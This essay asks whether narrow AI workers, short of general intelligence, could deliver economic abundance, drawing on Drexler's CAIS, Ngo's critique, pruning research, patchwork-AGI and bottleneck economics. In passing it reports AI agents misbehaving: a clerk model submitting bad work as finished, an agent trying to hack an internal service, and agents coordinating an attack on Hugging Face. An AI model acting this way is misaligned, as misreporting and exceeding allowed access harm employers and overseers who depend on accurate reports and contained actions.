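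Reliability falls as the job gets broader. Waymo's taxis have one task, which they repeat tens of thousands of times a day on roads the company has chosen. An AI clerk handles new documents and requests every day, but each task usually has a clear end. An AI manager has to decide which tasks are worth doing, and the results of its choices may not be clear for months. Within each kind of work, the most dependable systems also have the narrowest jobs, such as placing a single part in a factory or offering a ride to the nearest driver.

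The workers also need different kinds of human backup. A Waymo car can stop and request help when it has low confidence in what to do, so a small remote staff can look after a large fleet. An AI clerk often submits bad work as finished, as GPT-5.5 did with its picture of the bathroom, so someone has to check all of its work. The AI managers failed to detect that they needed help with the onions or the eggs, so they depended on employees who happened to know better and felt free to tell them.

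This makes it possible to estimate where automation will save the most labor. If a system completes 96 of 100 tasks and flags the four it fails, people have to deal with only those four, but without the flags they may have to check all 100.

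## Whether a useful autonomous worker needs general intelligence

The cases that an AI clerk hands back to people are likely to be the hardest ones, so their share of the working time is larger than their share of the cases. Suppose a system handles 97% of a clerk's cases, and each of the other 3% takes ten times as long as an ordinary case. If an ordinary case takes one minute, 100 cases used to take 97 + 30 = 127 minutes. People still spend 30 minutes on the hard cases, which is 24% of the original time, so the system saves 76%.

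An employer with 100 clerks could then do the same work with 24. The system might achieve this without anything like general intelligence, much as the anonymous commenter told rlsj in 2014. But handling a few more cases would still save a lot of work. If a better system handled 99% of cases, the work left for people would fall from 24% of the original time to 8%. To run the office with no clerks, the employer would need a system that can handle every case.

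### Why exceptions call for broad knowledge

Suppose a clerk at an electricity company updates customers' accounts. A woman writes that her husband, the account holder, died in March. She has been living with her sister since the couple's house flooded, and the company keeps billing her. The clerk has to know that the widow may not yet have legal authority over the account, that wiring may be dangerous after a flood, and that this is a bad time to send her a final demand. A large company gets unusual letters like this every day, and no two are the same.

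In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander explains that a system that learns from examples has difficulty in situations with few precedents, such as planning a defense against a nuclear attack, because it has little to learn from. People get by with common sense, which he thinks comes from understanding thousands of different subjects and so having a basic idea of how the world works.

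The report Alexander was reviewing, *Reframing Superintelligence* by the engineer Eric Drexler (2019), suggests a partial solution. A human clerk learns mostly from her own cases, but a developer can train one system on the experience of every copy in use, as companies do with driverless cars. If a problem comes up once in ten years in one office, it will come up about 1,000 times a year across 10,000 offices, so a narrow system can learn to handle it as routine.

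Pooling works for exceptions that recur, if the offices are allowed to share their records. It helps much less when a new law or a pandemic creates problems that no office has handled before. The system also has to recognize that a case is an exception, which can take broad knowledge. If the widow enclosed a correctly completed change-of-address form with her letter, a narrow system might process the form, ignore the letter and send the final demands to her sister's house.

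### Many services instead of one general agent

Drexler's larger proposal is *Comprehensive AI Services*, or CAIS. A service does a limited task, such as translating a document or planning a delivery route, so no single service needs every skill. To meet new demands, society needs only a general ability to create new services. Drexler argues that AI can provide this too, because developing a service also consists of tasks: defining what it should do, designing it, testing it, putting it to work and improving it in response to feedback.

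The electricity company could use such development services if floods became common. One service might detect that many of the letters the company's staff were handling had something in common. A manager would ask for a new service to deal with them, and other services would build it and test it on old letters. The company wouldn't need a single system that could both answer letters and design software. Drexler expects this process to eventually produce services that can do nearly every task people want done, and do it better than humans can.

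Drexler argues that general capability doesn't have to belong to a single agent that modifies itself and pursues broad goals in the world, which is what he means by an AGI agent. He isn't claiming that society can do without general capability, and he writes that the "C" in Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI. If AGI just means a system that can do most intellectual work, the whole collection of services might qualify.

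Drexler thinks separate services would be easier to control. Engineers can test each one alone, reuse those that have proved reliable, and have independent services check one another's work. Developers also have reason to make a service more efficient by removing abilities its task doesn't require. But he acknowledges that criminals could use the services, that people could use them to build an AGI agent, and that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

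### Whether separate services can compete

In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that services could match a unified system, because he thought many complex tasks don't divide neatly. To write his critique, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he drew on conversations, essays and general background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing.

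Ngo accepted that a unified system might have parts, but thought people were poor at designing them. In *end-to-end training*, developers train a whole system on the final result, and its internal divisions form during training. Ngo pointed out that systems trained this way were already outperforming systems whose parts people had specified. A collection of services that humans can understand gives up some of this advantage.

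People also use the same mental abilities, such as memory and reasoning, for most of their tasks. If a thousand services need those abilities, it may be cheaper to build them once, in one system. A system that could learn new tasks as quickly as a person does would also save its owner from training a new service for each one.

Finally, Ngo expected companies to remove people who slow their services down, including a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice. He expected them to then merge the services into a system with a goal like maximizing shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous, but thought competition gave companies little reason to hand over strategic decisions. His view is plausible for decisions that can wait a week, but less so for those of the plumbing distributor, whose rivals changed prices every few minutes.

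Even so, Ngo was broadly sympathetic to the part of Drexler's forecast most relevant to rlsj. He thought AI services might replace people in most mentally difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system better than humans at nearly everything. For example, a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding the law as they do. His main objections concern the more powerful systems that might come later.

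### What language models changed

Drexler's report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, argues that the report neglected what researchers now call *foundation models*, which developers train on a very wide range of data and then adapt to many jobs. The report had given the post's author the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy.

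Drexler reassessed his model in 2023. He had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but a single language model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this weakened his argument that one broad system would be harder to build than many narrow ones, and that general agents now looked easier to achieve. But he still thought his model described the industry well, because companies were adapting general models to particular tasks. He knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable than a group of services.

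His reassessment shows that a narrow role doesn't require a narrow model. A general model that an employer uses only to process invoices will look like a clerk, but it still has its other abilities. The OpenAI agent that got stuck on a spreadsheet in May 2026 had a clerk's task, but it had enough hacking skill to try to break into an internal service, which a model trained only to read spreadsheets could not have done.

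### Evidence for broad training

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark observe in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) that the most competent AI systems in any field are now general. The best models at mathematics can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking. Even developers who want a specialized model usually start from a general one and train it further.

Training on varied data can help robots do physical work. *π0.5* (2025), from the American company Physical Intelligence, describes a robot model that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, including other kinds of robots and pictures and text from the web. When the company left out the data from other robots, the model did worse in unfamiliar homes. Data from elsewhere is valuable because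 housework varies widely and no company can record a robot in every kitchen.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) directly compares a specialized system with a general model on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. For the specialized system, OpenAI's engineers gave a model extra training in programming and designed a strategy for choosing which answers to submit. It scored around the middle of the human contestants. A later general model, o3, reached the gold-medal standard on the same problems with the same submission limit and without such a strategy.

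This result supports Ngo's point about hand-designed parts, but o3 was also newer and had more training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generality. Claude Fable 5.2's success against specialized systems on a simulated robot has the same weakness as evidence. General models get far more money and computing power than most specialized ones, which probably explains some of their lead.

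### Evidence for narrow systems

AlphaFold, made by Google DeepMind, is the best-known exception to Michaud and colleagues' observation. It predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks, and it can't do unrelated tasks such as answering email. In a blind contest in 2020, many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

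AlphaFold had unusually good conditions for a specialized system. It could learn from the shapes of well over 100,000 proteins, which biologists had spent decades measuring, and researchers could check its predictions against new measurements. Few clerical jobs have both such a clearly defined problem and so many reliable examples to learn from.

Some narrow systems do come to handle most of their own exceptions. Machines have read addresses on envelopes for decades, and the US Postal Service sends pictures of the ones they can't read to human workers. In the late 1990s it had 55 centers for this work. It closed them as the machines improved, and by 2013 only two were left. The machines could take over most of this work because the exceptions were still addresses, just badly written ones, and the Postal Service had collected millions of them.

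*Less is More* (Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) compares general language models with a specialist network of about five million weights, trained on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles and shuffled copies of them. The network solved 87% of a set of extremely hard puzzles, while the language models, some more than 100,000 times as large, solved none. But a language model can write an ordinary program that solves any Sudoku. The general model then acts like one of Drexler's development services, and its owner can use the narrow program from then on.

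For office work, *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) argues that most of what agents do is repetitive. An agent may call a language model thousands of times to pull a date from a form or put an answer in a fixed format, and a small model can do this much more cheaply than a large one. The paper recommends combining models of different sizes when a job also requires open-ended conversation. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) also recommends small models by default and large ones for the hardest cases, such as those requiring careful judgment about safety.

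Neither recommendation shows that a small model can do a whole clerical job alone, since both include a larger model for what the small one can't do. The saving could still be large. Suppose a small model costs one cent per case and a large one 20 cents. Sending 1,000 cases to the large model costs $200. If the small model does 970 and the large one does the 30 it can't do, the total is $15.70.

This arrangement depends on sending the right cases to the large model. If the small model mistakes an exception for a routine case, a resulting loss of $1,000 would cancel the savings on more than 5,000 cases. The company may therefore want a fairly capable model to sort the mail, even if a simple one answers most of it.

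### Why a narrow skill may need broad training

Michaud and colleagues investigated whether a developer can always train a specialist from scratch. They used an artificial task in which a network sees a string of ones and zeros and has to determine whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Four simple versions of the task each used a different set of four positions, and a fifth, composite version used all 16.

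They trained 40 networks on all five versions together, and 27 of them learned the composite task within two billion examples, most in fewer than 200 million. When they trained 40 networks on only the composite task, none learned it within two billion examples, even though every example was about the skill they wanted.

The likely explanation is that the first group learned the skill in stages. A network can learn to compute whether each set of four has an odd or even number of ones, then learn to combine the four answers. A network trained only on the composite task is not rewarded for solving one part of it, so it has to learn the whole solution at once. Networks with two internal layers also learned faster than those with one, which fits this explanation because the second layer can use the results of the first.

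A clerk's skills might depend on one another in a similar way. Detecting a fraudulent invoice requires reading it, adding up the items and knowing what an honest invoice looks like. A model trained only on invoices labeled "fraudulent" or "honest" might never learn these skills.

But Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and note that self-driving cars don't need to train on a wide range of text. The broad training in their experiment also covered only four simpler parts of the same problem. The result suggests that an AI clerk may need to learn the basics of office work first, but not that it needs to learn unrelated subjects such as Roman history.

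### Removing the skills a worker doesn't need

If broad training is necessary or just convenient, a developer could train a general model and then make a narrower one from it. One method is *pruning*, which deletes parts of the network and then retrains the rest on the desired task. Another is *distillation*, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. A developer might use either method to make a model that can process invoices but can't hack.

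Michaud and colleagues found that skills often overlap within a network, which makes pruning harder. They trained networks on two separate groups of the odd-or-even tasks, then pruned them to keep the composite skill from only one group. In some networks, a little more training brought back part of the skill they had tried to remove, while in others the skill was gone. The outcome depended on the random numbers used to start training.

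They got better results by training the network further on the wanted task before pruning, with a penalty that pushed unneeded connections toward zero. This concentrated the wanted skill in fewer parts. After this, they could prune more heavily, and they couldn't recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

They also tried to make narrow versions of more realistic models. For recognizing handwritten even digits, pruning a larger network worked better than distilling it or training a small one from scratch. Pruning was also more efficient than either for making a small language model specialized in Python code. But deleting parts of the language model at random and then retraining it worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python and retraining, so the knowledge of Python seems to be spread throughout the model.

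The tests on these realistic cases measured only how well the models did the wanted task, not whether they had lost other skills. The evidence for complete removal therefore comes from tiny networks doing an artificial task. A pruned clerk should be cheaper to run, but an employer who buys one can't yet be confident that nobody could restore its other abilities. This method also requires the developer to build the general model first, so somebody still has a system that can do much more than office work.

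Michaud and colleagues think the long-term prospects for narrow models depend on what makes these models general. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, developers should be able to copy out the ones they want. If its abilities all come from one method of reasoning, a narrow version might never be as good as the original.

### Jobs that need a general system

A company may use a general system because nothing else can do the job, or only because the general system is cheaper. Suppose a specialized system costs $2 million to develop and one cent per case to run, while an existing general model costs $100,000 to adapt and 20 cents per case to run. The specialized system costs $1.9 million more at the start but saves 19 cents per case, so the general model is cheaper if the company has fewer than 10 million cases.

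If a specialized system recovers its extra cost after 10 million cases, a bank that screens that many payments a month would recover it in one month. An office with 50,000 cases a year would need 200 years, so it should use the general model. Neither job needs a general system. The office benefits from one because it has too few cases to pay for its own specialist, and somebody else has already paid for the general model's broad training. If a law prohibited general systems, a machine could still process the office's invoices, but at a higher cost.

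A job needs broad ability if nobody can list the kinds of cases in advance or gather enough examples of them, and no person is available to handle the cases a narrow system can't. A narrow system fails on the widow's letter only if the company has no human clerk to pass it to. An employer who keeps a few people for exceptions can get most of the savings from narrow workers, as long as the exceptions reach those people.

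Of the workers on rlsj's list, the assembly-line worker needs broad knowledge least, because the factory can remove most surprises before they reach the machine. A laborer on a building site faces more surprises. The clerk needs broad knowledge for only a small share of cases, but those cases take a lot of time. The low-level manager needs it most, since much of a manager's work is handling problems the staff couldn't resolve. Mona, the AI manager in Stockholm, could order supplies but needed to know more about kitchens.

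An AI clerk with this much breadth could still fall well short of AGI, because it would only need to know enough about floods, inheritance and grieving customers to handle the electricity company's mail. It is less clear how much breadth an AI manager needs, because AI managers have so far relied on people to correct them.

### When narrow workers form a general system

An employer who buys only narrow workers might still end up with a general system if those workers pass work to one another. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) calls this *patchwork AGI* and describes it as a group of agents that each fall short of AGI but have complementary skills and tools, so that together they can do what none can do alone.

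They give the example of a group of agents writing a financial report. One agent divides up the work. A second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts revenue and profit figures from them, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyze the trends. The first agent then combines the results. This shows how a group can gain a new ability, but writing financial reports is still a narrow job. A patchwork would count as AGI only if it could do the same across most kinds of intellectual work.

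Tomašev and colleagues expect specialist models to remain in use because the most advanced models are too expensive for most tasks, and businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. How closely the specialists work together will depend on the cost of connecting them, which shared standards lower, such as the Model Context Protocol for linking models to tools. The patchwork of specialists might then develop gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better program for assigning tasks.

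The electricity company could use five agents to answer the widow. One would extract the facts from her letter, another would look up the rules on inheritance, a third would look up the safety advice for flooded houses, a fourth would write the reply, and a fifth would coordinate the others. Together they can take on cases that none of them could handle alone, but the group may be less reliable than any of its members. If each agent does its part correctly 97% of the time, and their errors are independent, they get everything right only about 86% of the time.

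The coordinator also has to realize that a letter about a bill raises questions about inheritance and wiring. Ngo similarly objected to Drexler that a service that could combine other services for any new task would need a broad understanding of the world. In that case the system's general ability would come largely from the coordinator. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork of agents might also work without a coordinator, if the agents can find one another and borrow or buy the skills they lack. The agents that attacked Hugging Face organized themselves through a message board, but many were copies of the same general model, so they were hardly a group of narrow specialists.

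A patchwork could also include people. Agents might hire humans for narrow expert tasks or physical work while setting the objectives and coordinating everything themselves. Tomašev and colleagues would still count this as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

It may be hard to tell when a patchwork of agents has become generally intelligent, because testing any single agent would not reveal it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, and watching for clusters of agents that keep working closely together. Somebody would need to see the whole network to do this, but its parts may belong to many companies.

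Shared ownership also complicates operator control. If five suppliers provide the electricity company's agents, each supplier can correct only its own, and none may be clearly responsible for a cruel reply to the widow. Tomašev and colleagues would insulate markets of such agents from the open internet and the financial system, and have people check what the agents produce before it affects anything outside. These measures would restore some control, but the checks would require some of the labor that the company bought the agents to save.

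## Whether automating these jobs would bring abundance

A company gains less from its agents if it has to pay people to check them, and an economy has a similar problem. rlsj thought autonomous workers would be enough for a society of abundance, but that depends as much on the work they would leave to people as on the work they would do.

### Why the remaining tasks limit output

Suppose a builder buys robots that lay bricks and put up frames ten times as fast as his crew did. He still can't build ten times as many houses, because every house needs wiring and he has the same two electricians. Wiring is now the bottleneck task, and he can't make up for a lack of it by laying more bricks.

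The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If it is zero, tasks are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. Between zero and one, more of one task raises output, but only up to a limit, and at one or above there is no limit.

Economists often assume that the elasticity is the same for all tasks and at all levels of output. This gives a *constant-elasticity production function*, which works like an average in which the scarcest tasks count most. For an elasticity of 0.5 and an economy whose output starts at 1, the formula is

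output = 1 / (*s*₁/*p*₁ + *s*₂/*p*₂ + …),

where *s* is a task's share of all costs at the start and *p* is how many times as productive the task has become.

Suppose machines make workers ten times as productive at 80% of an economy's tasks and leave the other 20% unchanged. With the same workforce, output rises to 1 / (0.8/10 + 0.2/1) = 1/0.28, or about 3.6 times its old level. If machines do the 80% without any labor, the first term disappears and output rises to 1/0.2, or 5 times its old level, which is the most that automating those tasks can achieve.

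In these figures, the 80 displaced workers are idle. If all of them move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as the original 20, those tasks have five times as many workers, and output rises to 1 / (0.2/5), or 25 times its old level. If only half of them move, output rises to 15 times its old level. The builder may therefore gain more by retraining a bricklayer as an electrician than by buying a better bricklaying robot.

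The results depend heavily on the elasticity. An elasticity of 0.3, which the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti use in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), would lower the fivefold ceiling to about twofold and the 25-fold ceiling to about tenfold. With an elasticity of 1, output has no ceiling. Making 80% of tasks ten times as productive multiplies output by 6.3, and making them 1,000 times as productive multiplies it by about 250.

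Computers provide one reason to think the elasticity is below 1. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other tasks, businesses would probably have spent a growing share of their income on it as it got cheaper.

The example also assumes that the machines cost nothing to build, that people don't get better at the remaining tasks, and that everyone keeps wanting the same mix of things. It leaves out land, energy and materials. If fixed supplies of these account for half of the remaining 20%, output can't rise more than tenfold, however many people move into the other jobs. Cheap labor could help to build power plants and mines, so the supplies of energy and materials may not stay fixed, but the supply of land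 mostly will.

### How far rlsj's workers would go

A fivefold increase would be abundance by most standards. The world produces about $14,000 per person a year, and five times that is $70,000, more than Germany produces per person now. It would also take little work from each person. If everyone could do the remaining jobs, 100 people could share the work of 20 by each working one day a week instead of five. In principle, a society could therefore reach abundance without AGI if narrower machines took over 80% of its work.

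However, rlsj's list covers much less than 80%. Office support, production, construction and transport jobs make up roughly 30% of American employment. If these jobs account for 30% of tasks and machines do all of them for free, the formula gives an increase of about 43%, or a doubling if everyone who loses a job finds another. American output per person has roughly doubled since the early 1980s, and most people still need a job.

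People could instead keep today's standard of living and work about half as much. That might count as abundance in a rich country if everyone shared in it, but poor countries would still be far from it. Machines would also have to do much of the work of cooks, nurses, teachers and engineers to bring the larger gains.

### What economists expect

Published forecasts differ enormously, mainly because they assume different things about what AI will be able to do. The table compares four studies. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, gives the best-known cautious estimate. Jones and Tonetti consider a slow case and a fast one. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines an economy that has AGI. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, covers AI that can replace human labor across the economy.

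| Forecast | What AI can do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Profitably do about 5% of tasks within ten years | Productivity rises by at most 0.66% over ten years |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | Continue past patterns of automation | Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | Make all machines improve as fast as computers have | Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 |
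| Restrepo | Do all economically valuable work (AGI) | Output grows as fast as computing power, or faster if AI also does science |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Substitute broadly for human labor (AGI or close to it) | Growth about ten times as fast as today is plausible |

Acemoglu's method is simple. He started from a study suggesting that AI might affect about 20% of American work tasks, and estimated that companies could profitably automate just under a quarter of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He then multiplied this by an average cost saving of about 14.4%, which gives 0.66%. With the extra investment that AI would attract, he expected total output to rise by 1.1 to 1.6% over the decade, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

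The estimates of cost savings came from experiments with early chatbots, and other researchers soon got larger results with similar methods. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of the inputs and estimated 0.7 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. According to adhikars11 (2026), in *AI Economics*, Anthropic, which sells AI, used data on how people use Claude to estimate 0.7 to 1.8 points a year.

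AI agents have also improved a great deal since 2024, as their rising scores on the Remote Labor Index show. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Acemoglu still expected a gain of only about 0.55% over the next decade. An estimate of 5% of tasks in ten years now looks low, though he may be right that companies will be slow to profit from what agents can do.

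In Jones and Tonetti's model, unlike Acemoglu's, automation helps researchers produce new ideas, which in turn speed up automation. Growth still accelerates slowly because the tasks that people still do limit it. In the slow case, it reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the fast case, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the model must stop being realistic at some point before then.

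Neither case starts from AGI, but growth explodes only once machines have taken over the last essential tasks. If people must always do some of them, such as helping a patient with dementia through the night, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume that rate is 0.5% a year.

To calibrate the model, they asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. They found that machines had improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers since 1950. When they halved ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation, this minimum fell to 0.1 points. The dates in their forecasts depend on these estimates, but the general argument about bottlenecks doesn't.

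Critics mostly object to the assumed speed of automation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones allows for. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

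Restrepo and the Epoch researchers Erdil and Besiroglu disagree about what happens after AI can do everything. In both accounts, people no longer hold back growth. Restrepo treats the growth of computing power as given, so output can't explode unless computing power does. Erdil and Besiroglu assume the economy can spend extra output on more computers to run more AI workers, which produce still more output. They think this cycle could make growth explosive, but they don't claim high confidence, because regulation or shortages of physical inputs could interrupt it.

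Erdil and Matthew Barnett (2025) argued in another Epoch essay that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work throughout the economy, not from automating research. This supports rlsj's interest in clerks and laborers over artificial geniuses. But Erdil and Barnett had in mind much broader automation than replacing the four kinds of worker rlsj listed.

Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the risks of AI may arrive before most of the benefits, because bottlenecks limit the benefits until nearly all of an economy's weak links are strengthened, while an attacker only has to break one. An AI that was superhuman only at programming would add little to total output, since software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, but a criminal could use it to hack the financial system.

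### Gains that shrink on the way to the customer

Programming offers a direct test of the bottleneck theory, because researchers can measure output at each stage from typing code to releasing a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and could see some of their AI use in Microsoft's internal data. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, because some developers from the same week might have been using AI privately.

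Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180% more *commits*, or recorded sets of changes, and worked on 50% more projects, but released only 30% more software. Agents that work alongside a developer raised the number of lines of code by 741%, but pull requests by only 65% and releases by only 20%. Eastwood writes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer and colleagues didn't calculate an effect of autonomous agents on releases, since such agents can't release software directly.

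Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that has to follow, close to Jones and Tonetti's 0.3. One bottleneck is human review, which He and colleagues found was overstretched at the software company they studied. Another may be customers. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them.

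The study can't measure quality directly, and it leaves out the software that companies write for themselves. It also doesn't show that the bottlenecks are permanent, since AI could speed up the later stages too. *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems* (Mahmood, Bang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft tripled its engineering efficiency compared with using agents only for coding, by also using AI to choose tasks, review code and run the finished software. This is the company's own figure, and it applies to work with a measurable goal, such as making a database faster, while success at deciding what customers want is harder to measure.

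National statistics are harder to interpret. According to Fortune (2026), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson said in February 2026 that American data for 2025 suggested companies were entering a "harvest phase", in which their earlier investment in AI pays off. He wanted to see several more periods of strong growth before calling it a trend. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, also saw signs of AI's effect in revised figures that March. In August, Syverson (2026) concluded that we can't yet be certain whether AI has affected productivity across the whole economy.

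### Who receives the output

In the example with 100 workers, who gets the income depends on whether the displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks. If the machines' work is free and markets are competitive, the people who do those tasks receive all the income. If 80 workers stay idle, the other 20 share five times the old output, so each of them earns 25 times as much as before, and the 80 earn nothing. If all 80 move, everyone earns 25 times as much as before.

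Workers are in a strong position as long as they can do something essential that machines can't. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the share of income that goes to owners of machines eventually falls to zero if some tasks always need people, but rises to 100% if machines take over every task.

Restrepo concludes that with AGI, a worker would earn no more than it costs to run the computers that could replace her. Her wage wouldn't fall to zero, because employing her would free computing power for other uses. But computing power would keep growing while the number of workers wouldn't, so labor's share of income would shrink toward zero.

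Automating these jobs could take years. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. On those figures, computing power would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8-million-fold to match the brains of 8 billion people. If it doubled every year, that would take about 16 to 23 years. Automation would come sooner if AI can do many jobs with far less computing power than a brain, which may be the case.

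Restrepo also argues that AGI can't reduce *total* wages. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they did before, so a competitive market has to offer them at least as much. He acknowledges that this argument fails if the zone has to compete with AI companies for land or energy. He thinks the damage would be limited, since AI would help expand the supply of both and people would earn more from the land they own. People who own no land wouldn't receive that income. Total wages could also rise while a particular clerk's pay falls steeply.

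The deeper worry is that people would lose bargaining power. A nurse can ask for a raise because the hospital would lose something if she left, and a union can ask for more because the hospital would lose much more if all its members left. If AI can do her job for $5 an hour, her threat to leave gives her little bargaining power. Mohseni's bargaining model gives the same result for people in general. People might also lose political influence, which is their best way of claiming a share of the gains through taxes.

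An optimist can reply that societies have redistributed more as they grew richer. Around 1900, governments in today's rich countries spent less than 2% of national income on pensions, welfare and similar programs, and they now spend about 21% on average. If output rose fivefold, a 20% tax would raise as much as the economy's entire output today. A government could divide that sum equally among everyone and leave the owners of the machines four times today's total output. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and distributing the returns.

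This shows that redistribution would be affordable, but not that it would happen. Welfare spending grew in the 20th century along with voting rights, trade unions and industries that needed healthy, educated workers, so wealth may not have been the main cause. Qatar, which gets much of its income from oil and gas, is some evidence that redistribution could happen. It gives its citizens free health care, free education and well-paid government jobs, though it needs little of their labor to produce its gas. But citizens are a small minority of the population, and the migrant workers who built the country's cities get far less.

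Rich countries also share much less with people abroad than with their own citizens. In 2024, rich donor countries gave 0.33% of their national income in foreign aid, a tiny fraction of what they spent on social programs at home. If AI replaces call-center workers in Manila, the profits may go to shareholders in California, whom the Philippine government can't easily tax. So there could be abundance in the countries that own the machines and poverty in the countries that used to sell them cheap labor.

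### What would stay scarce

Some goods would remain scarce even if machines made everything else almost free. Land is the clearest case, because a city has only so many apartments within walking distance of its center. If everyone's income rises fivefold, buyers can bid up the price of those apartments, but no more people can live in them. Taller buildings and better trains would ease the shortage in cities, but houses on a particular beach would still be scarce.

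Status is scarce by definition, since only one in ten people can be in the top tenth. *What will be scarce?*, by Imas, describes experiments in which people would pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that others, chosen at random, couldn't have it. The buyers were anonymous, so they weren't trying to impress anyone. In another experiment, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made art by 44% but raised the value of AI-made art by only 21%, perhaps because a machine could always make another.

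Human attention is limited because a day has 24 hours. A robot can wash an old man and bring his dinner, but it can't provide a visit from his daughter. Imas expects that as machine-made goods get cheaper, people will spend more on services valued partly for human presence, such as teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality. When food got cheaper, people similarly spent the savings on other things, which is why the share of American workers in farming fell from about 40% in 1900 to under 2% now. Starbucks recently slowed its automation and hired more baristas per store because it concluded that hospitality keeps customers in its cafés.

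Restrepo is less sure that people will insist on a human. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never gets tired and is available at any hour, and asks who would still visit an ordinary therapist. Parents of a sick child would surely choose the more accurate doctor, human or AI. The art prints are weak evidence about such choices, because a buyer who prefers human-made art gives up nothing important. People may want human company most when little depends on the result, such as in a café or at a concert.

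Demand for human company would at least give displaced workers other jobs to move into, which matters a great deal in the example with 100 workers. But Imas thinks labor's total share of income may still shrink, and that the transition works best in rich countries, where people can afford to pay one another for attention. The transition may be much harder in countries whose workers make standardized goods for customers they never meet.

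## Whether a society could stop at narrow workers

Machines that did only the jobs on rlsj's list might double output per person, far less than economists expect from machines that can do everything. Sebastian_Hagen told rlsj in 2014 that competition would push people to build more general AI. To stop at narrow workers, a society would have to resist that pressure, and it would need a rule for which machines to allow.

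### What pushes developers further

Some of the pressure to build more general systems comes from the customers for narrow workers. In the earlier example, an office needed 24 clerks when its system handled 97% of cases, but only eight when the system handled 99%. If a clerk costs $50,000 a year, the better system is worth up to $800,000 a year more to that office, and it performs better mostly because its knowledge is broader. A supplier can therefore end up building increasingly general systems just by giving customers what they ask for.

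*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes a much larger source of potential revenue. The world produces about $100 trillion a year, and a company whose AI could replace most human labor might capture a significant fraction of it. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Investors who paid that much presumably expect AI to do more than narrow tasks such as invoice processing.

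Governments have military reasons to go beyond narrow workers. Aguirre thinks they talk in public about economic and scientific leadership, but privately see AGI as a military revolution comparable to nuclear weapons. An army that is content with robots that carry supplies might want more if it learns that an enemy is building a system that can plan a campaign.

Others want AI for science. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. This motive is harder to dismiss than profit, because patients would benefit even if they own no shares in an AI company.

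An AI programmer that seems to be a narrow worker can also speed up AI research and so help to build a general worker. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make these ratings. It also found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

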